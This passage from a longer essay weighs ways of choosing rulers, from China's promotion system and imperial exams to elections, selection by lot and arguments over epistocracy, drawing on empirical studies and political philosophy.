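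Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014), in *Political Selection in China*, offered a way to reconcile the two views. They studied provincial leaders in office between 1993 and 2009 and identified those who had once worked alongside a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven or nine people at the top of the Party. The average chance of promotion was 7%, and a one standard deviation increase in growth raised that chance by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for unconnected ones. Leaders with poor results were seldom promoted, whether or not they had connections.

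Jia and colleagues explain this by the danger of promoting a rival. In their model, the top leaders' payoff is

*R* + *ηa*,

where *R* is the value of holding office, *a* is the ability of the official they promote, and *η* is how much they care about ability. Suppose that *R* is 10, that an able official adds 10 and a weak one adds nothing, and that the leaders enjoy these benefits only if they stay in power. They have a 90% chance of doing so if they promote an ally and a 60% chance if they promote a stranger. Their expected payoffs are then:

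| Official promoted | Able | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 18 | 9 |
| Stranger | 12 | 6 |

Ability is worth 9 in an ally but only 6 in a stranger. If the leaders could get 13 by giving the job to somebody else, they would promote the able ally and reject the other three. In the real data, growth and connections reinforced each other most when the provincial leader was much younger than the patron. This fits the explanation, since politicians of the same age are more likely to compete for the same job.

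Su and Tao have the longest record, covering all provincial party secretaries and governors from 1978 to 2020. In simplified form, they estimated

chance of promotion next year = *α* × growth + *β* × work tie + other factors.

Growth here means the province's growth relative to the country's since the official took office. A work tie means the official had previously worked with the current top leader. The other factors include age, time in office, the province and the year. About 10% of these officials won promotion each year. Growth made no detectable difference, while a work tie raised the chance by 7.5 percentage points.

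Connected officials might also be more able or ambitious, so Su and Tao compared each official's chances before and after a change of top leader. An official who had worked with Hu Jintao, for example, gained a tie when Hu took over in 2002 and lost it when Xi Jinping replaced him ten years later. Measured this way, a tie added 17.5 points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 30 points. Ability cannot easily explain this effect, because officials do not become more able when their old boss takes power.

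Su and Tao conclude that individual merit played no significant role, which goes slightly too far. About a third of the officials in their sample had a tie to someone on the Standing Committee. If growth helped only these officials, an effect of 5.3 points for them would average less than 2 points across the whole sample. Su and Tao's simplest estimate rules out average effects above about 1.5 points, but their comparison of the same officials over time rules out only those above about 3. Their results leave some room for the pattern that Jia and colleagues found, although the two teams measured growth differently.

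The evidence that officials are promoted for growth is still fragile. Su and Tao list one study that found this effect only for party secretaries and another that found it only for governors. When the first study's researchers added more years of data, the effect disappeared.

### Competence, loyalty or both

Even leaders who cared only about ability should not simply promote whoever had the fastest growth, because growth also depends on luck. Suppose that ability accounts for a tenth of the variation in growth between provinces in any one year, and that the rest is luck that changes every year. Over three years some of the luck averages out, and ability accounts for

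1/(1 + 9/3) = 25%

of the variation in average growth. The other three-quarters would still be luck. Provincial leaders have also survived several earlier promotions. If these removed most of the incompetent, the remaining differences in ability may be too small for growth to reveal.

The system may therefore reward competence at lower levels. MacroPolo, a research project on China, reports that economic results appear to matter more for the promotion of lower-level officials. In one study listed by Su and Tao, growth improved county leaders' chances of promotion between 1999 and 2007 but reduced those of provincial party secretaries. Su and Tao doubt that promotion depends on merit at the bottom and patronage at the top, because county leaders also need allies to survive. A study of county leaders from 1999 to 2008 found that both growth and connections helped them win promotion, which suggests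 that the two can operate together.

China's formal assessments are less objective than some defenders suppose. According to Su and Tao, work achievements are one of five things on which an official is assessed, and economic growth is only part of them. The final rating depends on the opinions of peers, subordinates and superiors, as it would under Bell's proposal, and no formal rule links the rating to promotion. The Party first tried the system on county leaders in 1988 and moved to extend it to every level only in 1998, so the system cannot explain the rapid growth of the early reform years.

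Connections have become more important under Xi. *Experience vs. Connections*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises work by Jia and Yiqing Xu on 1,598 Central Committee members between 1982 and 2017. Officials who often moved between branches of the Party and state were 9.1 percentage points more likely to reach the Politburo than those who stayed in one. At the 2017 party congress this advantage disappeared, while ties to Xi mattered much more than ties to the top leader had before.

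Together, these findings are strong evidence that loyalty helps officials near the top and weaker evidence that competence does. Loyalty to a patron differs from good faith towards the public, since a loyal subordinate may help the patron steal or hide a disaster. Loyalty can also conflict with competence, because able officials attract offers from rival patrons, so a nervous leader may prefer a mediocre follower who has no other offers. In Su and Tao's data, 44% of officials with a work tie had a university education, compared with 57% of the others. This is only weak evidence of such a conflict, because a degree is a crude measure of ability and Deng Xiaoping promoted many old comrades who had spent their youth fighting instead of studying.

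### What happened when the imperial examinations ended

China's imperial examinations began under the Sui dynasty (581–618) and lasted about 1,300 years. The government abolished them in 1905, and the Qing dynasty fell within seven years. In a 2016 paper, the economists Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia investigated whether the two events were connected. Each prefecture had a quota of candidates who could pass the entry-level exam, so abolition removed many more opportunities per person in some places than in others. Across 262 prefectures, Bai and Jia found that those with higher quotas per person were more likely to produce revolutionaries after 1905 and had more uprisings in 1911.

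The likely reason is that people who had studied for years in the hope of office no longer had anything to gain from the dynasty. An exam can therefore keep ambitious people loyal even if few of them pass. This advantage does not depend on whether the exam chooses good officials. But an exam does not pacify everyone who fails it. Hong Xiuquan failed the imperial examinations four times before he led the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in the 1850s and 1860s that killed tens of millions of people.

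### Corruption, ossified hierarchy and legitimacy

Bell discusses three problems with his model in a chapter called *What's Wrong with Political Meritocracy*. He considers elections for China's top leaders politically unrealistic and looks for other remedies.

To reduce corruption, he recommends independent supervisory institutions and better moral education. Supervisors are hard to keep independent when the leaders they should watch control their careers. Moral education may help sincere officials, but insincere ones can repeat its lessons without believing them. Since 2012 the Communist Party has punished well over a million officials for corruption and other misconduct, including former members of the Politburo. Some of these cases may have been attacks on political rivals. But if the charges against the most senior officials were true, repeated promotion failed to keep some very corrupt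 people out of high office.

Bell's second problem is ossification, in which the people at the top become a closed class. Ziliotti illustrates the danger with a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A society ruled by wealthy warriors starts choosing its rulers by physical strength instead of family. Hardly anything changes, because only rich families can feed their children well enough to make them strong. Examinations can have the same effect if only rich families can afford the best schools.

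Bell suggests that leaders speak more humbly and that the ruling party admit people from diverse social groups. Speaking humbly is probably the weaker remedy, because leaders give nothing up by doing it. He also supports places at elite universities for disadvantaged students. Ziliotti goes further and argues that a system is meritocratic only if everyone has a fair chance to acquire the relevant abilities. China falls short of this standard. SCCEI reports that before 2017 descendants of prominent revolutionaries were more likely than others to start their careers in high posts.

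Age and term limits are also meant to prevent ossification, but the people at the top can change them. China abolished its two-term limit for presidents in 2018. In 2022 Xi Jinping began a third term as Party leader at 69, although Politburo members aged 68 or older had customarily retired.

The third problem is legitimacy, or whether citizens accept the leaders' right to rule. Bell thinks only more opportunities for political participation can solve it, and he has suggested a referendum on whether to keep the system. A referendum would at least show whether current citizens wanted the system. But later generations would not have approved it unless the vote were repeated, and repeated votes would subject top leaders to something like an election.

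### Confucian objections

Other Confucians think their tradition supports democracy. Some argue that people develop virtues such as humaneness and wisdom partly by taking part in politics, so rule by the virtuous few would leave everyone else less virtuous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Sungmoon Kim argues on more practical grounds that modern citizens disagree deeply about morality and economics, and that democracy is better at coordinating them and giving them an order they can accept as legitimate.

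In her 2017 paper, Ziliotti argues that nobody has a claim to office on the basis of merit. Egalitarians could still support some forms of political meritocracy, but only if these produced better results. She has since argued that democracy better promotes people's well-being and is therefore more faithful to Confucian values. Bai starts from a similar premise, that political authority comes from serving the people, but reaches the opposite conclusion because he thinks democracies with ignorant voters serve them badly. This part of the dispute depends on which system governs better, and China's growth cannot settle it if the promotion system did not cause that growth.

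In *What's wrong with the idea of letting virtuous elites rule?*, the philosopher Baldwin Wong argues that Confucian meritocracy would be unstable even if it selected leaders as intended. Unlike the people aboard Plato's ship, citizens disagree about where they want to go, so they also disagree about who is best at governing. Those who dislike the leaders' priorities can do little to change them and become estranged from the government. Wong expects these citizens to be mostly apathetic and to riot when the government seriously harms their interests before becoming apathetic again, whereas protesters in a democracy can wait for the next election.

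China's protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022 fit this description fairly well. They spread suddenly through many cities after a long period of little open opposition, and died down once the government dropped most of the restrictions. But the Communist Party has ruled since 1949, so a country can apparently go through such cycles for decades without collapsing. Bai and Jia's evidence also complicates Wong's argument, because it suggests that an open route to office can win over ambitious people who might otherwise organise a revolt. Such a route would do less to win over citizens who never wanted to be officials.

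### Tong's hybrid

*Defensible Democratic Meritocracy* (Tong 2025) tries to keep the career ladder while taking promotions out of superiors' hands. Tong's main worry about elections is that they pit citizens against each other. On this view, competition does the most harm when the stakes are high and many people take part. Two friends who bet lunch on a tennis match will probably stay friends. Two professional teams may come to hate each other, but hardly anyone else suffers. A national election involves much of the population in a fight for control of a powerful state. A career ladder limits the contest to officials and lowers the stakes, because each promotion brings only a little more power.

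In Tong's system, voters elect a legislature by proportional representation, which gives each party seats in proportion to its votes. The legislature makes laws but does not choose the government. Career officials become ministers and lead the executive together. When a provincial transport department needs a new head, for example, a random sample of citizens spends several days reviewing the records of city transport chiefs and promotes one of them. Another random panel decides whether a national minister who has not reached the term limit may serve again.

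This would stop top leaders from filling the posts below them with allies, which is the patronage that Su and Tao found. It would also give officials a reason to listen to the public, because any citizen might sit on the next panel. Tong thinks panels would have an easier task than voters, who have to weigh a government's whole record against the opposition's promises. A panel would judge only how well someone had run, for example, a transport department.

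But a panel can judge officials only on the information it receives. Su and Tao report that local officials easily manipulate the statistics used in assessments, and they would have the same reason to mislead citizens that they have for misleading superiors. Panels might also reward luck, as superiors do. And because each panel judges one official in one field, citizens who disliked the government's general direction could not replace the whole government at once. They could elect a different legislature, but it would have to work with the same ministers.

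Tong presents the hybrid as an ideal and leaves open whether any existing country should adopt it. The promotion panels could be useful even without the rest of the plan, since a one-party state could introduce them without holding national elections. But leaders who stay in power by promoting their allies would have little reason to do so.

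## Filling offices by election or by lot

A citizens' panel that reviews an official's record does roughly what voters do when they decide whether to keep a government. James Madison defended elections in *Federalist 57* against critics of the proposed US Constitution, who warned in 1788 that the House of Representatives would sacrifice the many to the few. He argued that a constitution should first find rulers with the most wisdom to recognise the common good and the most virtue to pursue it, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous in office. He relied on elections for the first task and mainly on short terms for the second.

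Madison knew that elections could also pick the wrong people. In Federalist 10, he hoped that representatives would "refine and enlarge the public views", but he warned that men with "sinister designs" might win votes by intrigue or corruption and then betray the people. Landa and Pevnick quote both passages in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*. Madison's remedy was large electoral districts, where there would be more good candidates and a dishonest one would have to deceive more voters.

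### Why elections favour distinguished people

Voters need a reason to prefer one candidate to another, so to win, a candidate has to stand out in a way they like. The French political theorist Bernard Manin developed this point in *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997). Elections leave ordinary citizens to decide which qualities count, as Manin explained in an interview translated by Equality by Lot (2016), a blog about sortition. Elections therefore have a democratic side as well as an aristocratic one.

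Philosophers from Aristotle to Rousseau called elections aristocratic compared with choosing by lot. The Americans who debated the Constitution no longer had the lot in mind, but both sides believed that elections pick people who are in some way superior to those who elect them. According to Manin's chapter *The principle of distinction*, the founders of representative government firmly believed that representatives should rank above most of their constituents in wealth, talent and virtue.

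Elections are therefore partly a way of choosing by merit, as voters judge it. But voters can admire qualities that have little to do with governing, such as fame or good looks. Campaigns also cost money, which gives rich candidates an advantage.

### Selecting good rulers and changing how they behave

Landa and Pevnick argue that elections can improve government in two ways, which they call selection and treatment. Selection concerns who wins. If voters keep officials who do well and replace those who do badly, the worst officials should have the shortest careers.

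Treatment is the effect of holding office on a person's conduct. A legislator's vote is far more likely to decide a question than a citizen's vote in a referendum, so the legislator has more reason to study the question. Even a selfish legislator who wants to be re-elected also has a reason to produce results that voters like. Landa and Pevnick think good government needs both incentives, because someone with a decisive vote and no voters to answer to may be more tempted to use that vote for private gain.

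Treatment is the more important channel for anyone who thinks most people are unworthy of power, because it does not require finding worthy people first. Voters must still be able to recognise bad results, but this is easier than knowing how to avoid them. A voter can tell that the economy is doing badly without knowing what would fix it. However, if voters follow policy without understanding it, officials may pander to them by choosing a popular mistake over an unpopular remedy.

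Landa and Pevnick also think elections can overcome the demographic objection, because if the people who win share a harmful bias, voters will see poor results and elect someone else. But this corrects only biases whose effects most voters notice and dislike. They accept that a majority may ignore an official's bias against a minority, and add that direct democracy has the same problem. They are also describing well-designed elections rather than those of any particular country.

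### The ability and origins of Swedish politicians

Economic theory gives a reason to expect mediocre politicians, since able people usually have to give up better careers to enter politics. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, tested this with Swedish records of more than 200,000 people who ran for local or national office between 1982 and 2010. They linked the candidates to tax and family records and to the tests that nearly all young men took for military service. A written test measured general intelligence. Psychologists interviewed men with average or better results and scored their leadership on traits such as perseverance and emotional stability.

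| Group | Intelligence score (1–9) | Leadership score (1–9) | Years of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5.1 | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Candidates for local councils who lost | 5.6 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Local councillors | 6.0 | 5.9 | 13.1 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 6.8 | 14.5 |

The two scores cover only men born between 1951 and 1980. The average member of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above the population mean in intelligence, higher than about 80% of men if scores follow a bell curve. Mayors scored about as well as chief executives of companies with 25 to 249 employees, who earned considerably more.

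Family advantage does not fully explain why politicians score higher than the population. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their siblings and found that councillors' lead over their siblings in intelligence was 70% as large as their lead over the population. For leadership it was 78% as large.

Councillors also came from all kinds of families. Their fathers' incomes averaged the 51st percentile, close to the population average. Dal Bó and colleagues call the Swedish system an "inclusive meritocracy", but by their figures "inclusive" describes local councils better than parliament. About 24% of members of parliament had fathers in the highest of six occupational classes, compared with 10% of the population.

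Swedish voters deserve only part of the credit for this. They choose mainly between party lists, and candidates near the top of a list usually get the seats. The parties put their most able candidates there, especially where elections are close. In *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man*, Besley, Folke and colleagues (2017) argue that this screening is limited because able candidates may win more votes but also become rivals to the party leader. Leaders therefore weigh winning votes against keeping their own position. The Swedish data strongly support the paper's prediction that mediocre leaders have mediocre followers. Chinese leaders who promote allies face a similar choice, but a Swedish party that protects its leader this way risks losing votes to another party.

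The Swedish study is strong evidence that elections can select for competence, at least in a rich country with healthy parties. It provides no evidence about whether they select for good faith, because none of its measures tests honesty.

### Whether the hope of re-election improves conduct

Term limits make it possible to study treatment separately from selection, because they bar some officials from re-election and not others. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) studies US governors between 1950 and 2000. Its main evidence comes from 14 states that limited governors to one term and later allowed two.

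In their model, a governor is either competent or incompetent and chooses whether to work hard. The chance of good results is

P(competent) × [P(works hard) + P(coasts) × *γ*],

where *γ* is the chance that a competent governor succeeds while coasting. Incompetent governors never succeed. Suppose that half of new governors are competent, that *γ* is 80%, and that voters re-elect only those who succeed. Governors work hard only if they can run again. The table sets this example beside what Alt and colleagues found, with both findings measured against first-term governors who could not run again.

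| Governor | Chance of good results in the example | Economic growth in the data | State spending per person in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term, cannot run again | 50% × 80% = 40% | Baseline | Baseline |
| First term, can run again | 50% × 100% = 50% | 0.66 points higher | About 5% lower |
| Second term, cannot run again | 100% × 80% = 80% | 0.45 points higher | About 4% lower |

The governors who could run again had won the same number of elections as the first group who could not, so the difference in growth between them should come from the incentive to run again. That difference was about a quarter of these states' average growth rate. Another group also could not run again, but voters had already judged them once. Taxes and borrowing costs were also lower under this group, and under the governors who could run again, than under the first group.

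The evidence for selection is weaker than the evidence for treatment. The growth difference of 0.45 points is not statistically significant, although excluding the governors who were in office when the rules changed raises it to 0.54 and makes it marginally significant. Second-term governors may also do better because they have four years of experience, an effect Alt and colleagues could not separate from selection. *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* criticizes such studies more broadly because people who win enough elections to reach a term limit may differ from those who don't. This criticism matters less for the comparison between two groups of first-term governors.

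Low taxes and spending are also debatable signs of good government. Alt and colleagues use them partly because American voters tend to punish governors who raise them. A governor who neglected the state's schools would do well on this measure. Growth and borrowing costs are less controversial, since hardly anyone wants a stagnant economy or higher interest payments.

Using federal audits of local governments in Brazil, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money than mayors who could not. Elections can therefore make some dishonest officials behave better. But the effect depends on officials wanting another term, and those in a final term may behave as if nobody could remove them.

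For the same reason, term limits have a drawback. The political scientist Anthony Fowler warns in a review of the research that they also remove high-quality officials.

### Parliaments of graduates

Elections now produce something close to the educated ruling class that Mill wanted, without giving anyone extra votes. *A not so universal suffrage* (Bovens and Wille, 2017) reports that almost 90% of members of parliament in Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany and the Netherlands had been through higher education, while up to 70% of voters in most of these countries had not. The share of British Labour MPs who were graduates rose from under 20% before the Second World War to 88% by 2017.

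More recent figures are similar. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Unequal Democracies* found that across the parliaments of Britain, France, Poland, Spain and Turkey, over 85% of members had a university education and very few came from the working class. In 2025, 81% of Bundestag members had a degree, according to the University of Europe for Applied Sciences' *Share of Academics in the Bundestag* (2025). The University of Vienna's *The decline of workers’ descriptive representation* (2026) describes a study of about 2,000 ministers in eight European democracies, which found far fewer working-class ministers than in the postwar decades.

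These findings do not contradict the Swedish study, because Bovens and Wille measured politicians' own education, while the Swedish study measured the class they were born into. A bus driver's daughter who becomes a lawyer and enters parliament makes it more representative by class of birth but less representative by education. Which measure matters more depends on whether politicians like her still share the views and interests of the people they grew up with.

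Bovens and Wille argue that parliaments full of graduates often neglect some of the majority's concerns, because graduates tend to see immigration and European integration as opportunities, while less educated citizens are more likely to worry about them. This is an example of the demographic objection. Voters can correct the problem by supporting different parties, and there is some sign of this in Germany, where 61% of members of parliament from the right-wing populist AfD had degrees, compared with 91% of those from the Christian Democrats and the Greens. But voters can choose only among the candidates that parties put forward.

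### How a modern random assembly works

In a country where 70% of adults have no degree, a legislature of 300 adults drawn at random would have about 210 members without one, compared with 30 in an elected legislature of the same size that is 90% graduates. This closer match to the population is part of the appeal of sortition, which several countries have revived on a small scale through citizens' assemblies.

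Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, followed the usual method. The organisers wrote to 30,000 randomly chosen households, and about 1,750 people volunteered. A computer then picked 110 of them at random, within limits that made the group match the country in age, sex, ethnicity, education, region and concern about climate change. Over six weekends, members heard from experts and campaigners, discussed the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators, and voted by secret ballot on recommendations to parliament.

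Most such assemblies only advise. The best-known success was in Ireland, where an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters backed lifting the constitutional ban the next year. But in 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly's work, though the government had changed the wording. Assemblies have also discussed voting systems, assisted dying and, as a later section describes, AI.

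### Guerrero and Landemore on ruling by lot

Some philosophers want lawmakers to be chosen by lot. In 2014 the American philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposed replacing the elected legislature with 20 or so legislatures, each covering a single subject such as health or transport. Each would have 300 well-paid members, drawn by lot for three-year terms, with 100 replaced every year. They would study their subject and consult the public before writing laws.

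Guerrero mainly argues that elections fail to hold politicians to account. Most voters do not know what their representatives do, so they cannot reward or punish it. Companies and wealthy donors know what they want and can help candidates who provide it, but legislators chosen by lot would not need donors. The evidence on governors and mayors suggests that he underestimates elections, since those who can run again behave differently from those who cannot. His argument is stronger for ordinary legislators, because voters find it hard to tell which of several hundred members is responsible for a bad law.

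Landemore proposes a general assembly of 150 to 1,000 people chosen by lot and linked to the wider public through online consultations and open forums. Besides her argument for varied ways of thinking, she appeals to equality, since everyone, however shy, would have the same chance of a seat.

Members of a single-subject assembly have less to learn, but Landa and Pevnick point out that political problems are connected. A health assembly cannot judge whether a new hospital is worth more than a new railway. Transport policy affects the environment, and 20 separate bodies could each burden the same group without noticing. Landemore's general assembly can weigh such things together, but its members have to learn about every subject.

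### Accountability without re-election

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that rule by a random assembly would require "blind deference" from everyone else. Suppose that 60% of citizens oppose a new tax, as do 60% of the assembly when it first meets. After a month of study, 60% of the assembly supports the tax and makes it law. Studying the tax has made the assembly's opinions less like those of the public it is supposed to mirror. Defenders can say that the assembly decided as the public would have if it had studied the question. But most citizens still oppose the tax, and they neither chose the members nor can vote them out.

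Citizens also defer to judges and central bankers whom they cannot remove, so Lafont's objection does not rule out every use of selection by lot. It is much stronger against a legislature with power over everything. Holding a referendum on each proposal, as Ireland does for constitutional changes, avoids this problem but returns the decision to voters who have not studied the proposal. Lafont prefers assemblies that inform the public or challenge existing policies without making the final decision.

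Nadia Urbinati, an Italian political theorist who co-wrote a book with Lafont against rule by lot, argues that an equal chance of office is a poor substitute for an equal vote. The chance would be small under Guerrero's proposal, whose 20 legislatures would recruit about 2,000 people a year. In a country the size of the United States, with over 260 million adults, someone eligible for 60 years would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of ever serving. Everyone else could write to the legislators or protest but would have no vote in choosing them.

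Athens provides less support for modern sortition than its admirers sometimes suggest. In an interview with La Vie des idées, Manin said that Athenians saw their Council, which they filled by lot, as a board of officials rather than as representatives of the people. They saw the Assembly, which any citizen could attend, as the people itself. Urbinati agreed. Athens also examined officials' conduct when their terms ended, and citizens could prosecute them. A modern state could likewise prosecute a randomly chosen legislator for taking bribes, but it could hardly prosecute one for bad judgement without deterring sensible people from serving.

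### What the lot offers if most people are unworthy

A large assembly chosen by lot will be about as worthy as the population it is drawn from. If 10% of people are worthy of making laws, a random assembly of 301 will have about 30 worthy members and virtually no chance of a worthy majority. If 60% are worthy, a worthy majority is almost certain. The first premise of the argument for restricting access, that most people are unworthy of power, is therefore a much stronger objection to the lot than to screening that works. Defenders of the lot reply that training, discussion and the absence of self-selection make up for average ability.

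Training can make ordinary people much better informed about a subject, but it also exposes them all to the same source of error. Suppose untrained members are each right 55% of the time and err independently. A majority of 301 members is then right about 96% of the time. Now suppose nine briefings in ten are sound and raise each member's accuracy to 65%, while the tenth is misleading and lowers it to 40%. Members' average accuracy rises from 55% to 62.5%, yet the majority is now right only 90% of the time, because it is wrong whenever the briefing is misleading. Untrained citizens also share many errors, so real training would usually compare better than it does in this example. Still, whoever picks the experts has a lot of power. Letting opposing sides each present their case reduces that power, as in a court.

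Discussion can bring out what different members know if a few talkative people do not dominate. It does less to secure good faith, because having to give public reasons may restrain selfish members but may also teach them to disguise their motives. Each member of an evenly divided assembly of 301 has about a 1 in 22 chance of casting the deciding vote, which is a good reason to study but also makes the vote worth buying. Landa and Pevnick's warning about power without accountability applies to these members.

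An assembly chosen by lot has some protection against bad faith. Selfish members want different things, and a company would have to bribe 151 of them to be sure of a majority. Because members do not face re-election, they can also vote in secret, so a briber cannot check how they voted. Elected legislators usually vote in public so that voters can judge them, but this also lets a briber check their votes. A single powerful office filled by lot would have none of this protection.

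Choosing by lot avoids self-selection only if nearly everyone selected agrees to serve, but only about 6% of the households invited to Climate Assembly UK produced a volunteer. The organisers could correct for age and education, but not for honesty or desire for power. Avoiding self-selection is also less useful where good people seek office. The Danish students who wanted public careers were more honest than the others, and Swedish candidates are more able than average even before voters and parties have finished choosing. Replacing Sweden's parliament with a random sample would give up a large advantage in measured ability for an uncertain gain in honesty. As an earlier section showed, a lot beats screening only when unworthy people seek office so eagerly that screening cannot make up for it.

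The lot's clearest advantage is that nobody picks the winners, which makes capture harder, though not impossible. In 2018 the Irish assembly discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members by telephoning contacts instead of following the random procedure. But a state can hold the draw in public and let anyone check it, whereas nobody can see what the members of a promotion board are thinking.

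Choosing by lot is most useful where elected politicians have a conflict of interest and the task is narrow enough to learn. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 randomly selected citizens to review its voting system, in which every elected politician has a stake. After almost a year of study and public hearings, they recommended a new system by 146 votes to 7. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in a referendum, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed.

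## Whether better judgement gives a right to rule

Every procedure examined so far may fail to find the people worthy of power. Even if one succeeded, and the people it found would govern better than anyone else, they might still have no right to rule. Someone who believes that most people are unworthy of power has a view about who would use power well, but needs a further argument to show who has a right to hold it.

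### The step from expertise to authority

Estlund sets out the argument for rule by the wise in three steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on how people voted.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
3. Those people should therefore have authority over everyone else.

Estlund accepts the first two steps. Anyone who denies the first has to say that a law cannot be unjust if a majority passed it properly. The second requires only that some people know more than others, not that anyone is infallible. He rejects the third step, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies this criticism to the idea that economists should have more votes because they know best.

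A doctor knows more about medicine than a patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, as Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. Most citizens never consented to their government, so political power needs another justification, which Estlund says must be one that everyone with a "qualified" point of view could accept. A view can be qualified even if it is mistaken. A state may not force atheists to follow Catholic doctrine, even if the pope knows God's will, because their doubts are reasonable. But objections from Nazis, or from people who simply want to dominate others, don't count. Estlund doesn't fully list what disqualifies a view, so the test is hard to apply to less extreme cases.

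Estlund argues that Mill's proposal to give graduates extra votes fails this test, because a reasonable person could suspect that graduates share biases that cancel the benefits of their education. This is the demographic objection again, but here a reasonable suspicion is enough, even if it is mistaken.

Equal voting also gives some people power over others, since the majority rules the minority. Estlund thinks it needs less justification than giving some citizens extra votes, which ranks citizens and formally and permanently puts some under the rule of others. But he doesn't think fairness is enough to justify democracy, because flipping a coin to decide between two bills would be just as fair and much cheaper. He thinks democracy must also judge better than chance, in a way that can be recognised from all qualified points of view. That it does so is a factual premise, which voters' shared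 mistakes put in doubt for some questions.

### Whether democracy passes the same test

Mulligan replies in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* that an objection to one political system is unsound if it rules out every plausible system. He then applies Estlund's objection to democracy. He grants that, by Condorcet's theorem, more than 2,633 independent voters who are each right 52% of the time will outperform a despot who is right 98% of the time. But he argues a reasonable person could suspect that voters' shared biases cancel this advantage. Caplan's research, for example, suggests that Americans underestimate the economic benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners. So if reasonable suspicion is enough to rule out giving some people extra votes, it also rules out giving everyone an equal vote.

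Estlund can answer that equal voting is the default. Mulligan objects that if all political power needs a justification, the default is no government at all. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) also argues, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, that votes must be either equal or unequal, so anyone who accepts that people must vote cannot reject one arrangement for a reason that counts equally against the other.

Estlund allows people to reject extra votes for educated voters because those voters may have some harmful bias that nobody can name or test, given how often privileged groups have ruled badly. There is a strong reply to this, since majorities have often ruled badly too. Mulligan wants a stricter definition of a reasonable objection, one that requires some evidence. The dispute would then depend on whether educated voters or the whole electorate are more biased, and nobody has measured this well enough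 to settle it.

Estlund's test also permits epistocracy in some circumstances. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a country where almost everyone is a Nazi. Their objections would not count, so the test would not rule out rule by the few remaining citizens.

### When better judges would achieve less

Lippert-Rasmussen offers a simpler reason why better judgement may not justify more power. People may resist experts' decisions but accept being outvoted. Suppose experts would choose a vaccination plan that would save 1,000 lives if everyone took part, while voters would choose one that would save 800. If 60% of people comply with the experts' plan and 90% with the voters', and the benefits are proportional to compliance, the experts' plan saves 600 lives and the voters' plan saves 720.

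Weighted votes could also make it harder for losers to accept an election. Suppose that 30 citizens out of 100 have three votes each and the rest have one. A candidate backed by 27 of the 30 gets 81 of the 160 votes, and wins even if the other 73 citizens all vote for the opponent. Landa and Pevnick warn that publicly known results of this kind would give the loser a strong incentive to seek power by a coup or an uprising. Both arguments depend on how citizens would react, and neither would have much force if nearly everyone trusted the test that gave some people extra votes.

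### The ignorant jury

Brennan agrees that knowing better gives nobody a right to rule. In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, he says that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but has no right to force him to follow a diet. He instead bases his case for epistocracy on an "anti-authority tenet", which holds that people's ignorance, incompetence or moral unreasonableness about politics justifies reducing or removing their power over others.

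Brennan argues for this in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* by describing three juries. One ignores the trial and finds the defendant guilty. Another relies on wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The third convicts a man because he is a Muslim. Brennan thinks that none of these defendants has a duty to accept the verdict, and that a state that knows how the jury decided may not enforce it. He thinks this holds even if the defendant is guilty or the same jury judged other cases well.

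Brennan concludes that it is unjust to take someone's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through an incompetent decision. Governments do all these things, and voters choose who governs. He therefore thinks citizens have a right to a competent electorate as well as a competent jury.

The anti-authority tenet, like the claim that experts should rule, moves power from some citizens to others, though it sounds more modest. If 40 voters out of 100 lose the vote, each remaining voter's share of power rises from 1/100 to 1/60, and the 40 must still obey the law. They can ask who made the other 60 their bosses. Brennan accepts that restricted suffrage seems to fail Estlund's test, but argues that it is less unjust than letting incompetent people vote and would probably produce better results.

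### How far an electorate resembles a jury

Jurors decide one defendant's fate and do not have to live with the verdict, but voters have to live under the government they choose. This gives voters a claim to a say that jurors lack. Voting still isn't a private matter, because the choice also binds children and everyone who voted the other way. In *Against Epistocracy*, Moraro (2018) objects that Brennan overlooks how unequally bad voting affects citizens. This inequality can count for or against requiring voters to pass an exam. Comfortable voters may be careless about policies that hurt only the poor, but the poor are also more likely to fail an exam and lose the vote they could use to resist such policies.

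Nothing corrects a jury if all twelve jurors ignore the evidence. Brennan describes an ignorant electorate as one in which most voters choose at random, but such an electorate could still choose well, because random votes tend to cancel out and leave informed voters to settle the result. He can reply that people should not decide in this way even if the result is good. That reply is convincing for a jury in which nobody considered the evidence, but less so for an electorate whose informed voters decide the outcome. The case against universal suffrage therefore needs evidence both that voters know little and that they share errors.

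Actual juries are a poor model for a voter exam. American courts draw potential jurors at random from the adult population, remove some for bias or obvious incompetence, and then make sure that the jurors hear the evidence. The closest political equivalent is López-Guerra's lottery, which selects voters at random and trains them. A court can also question a few dozen people much more carefully than a state can question millions. Someone who fails a voter exam may lose their say over every law, which is a greater loss than being kept off one jury.

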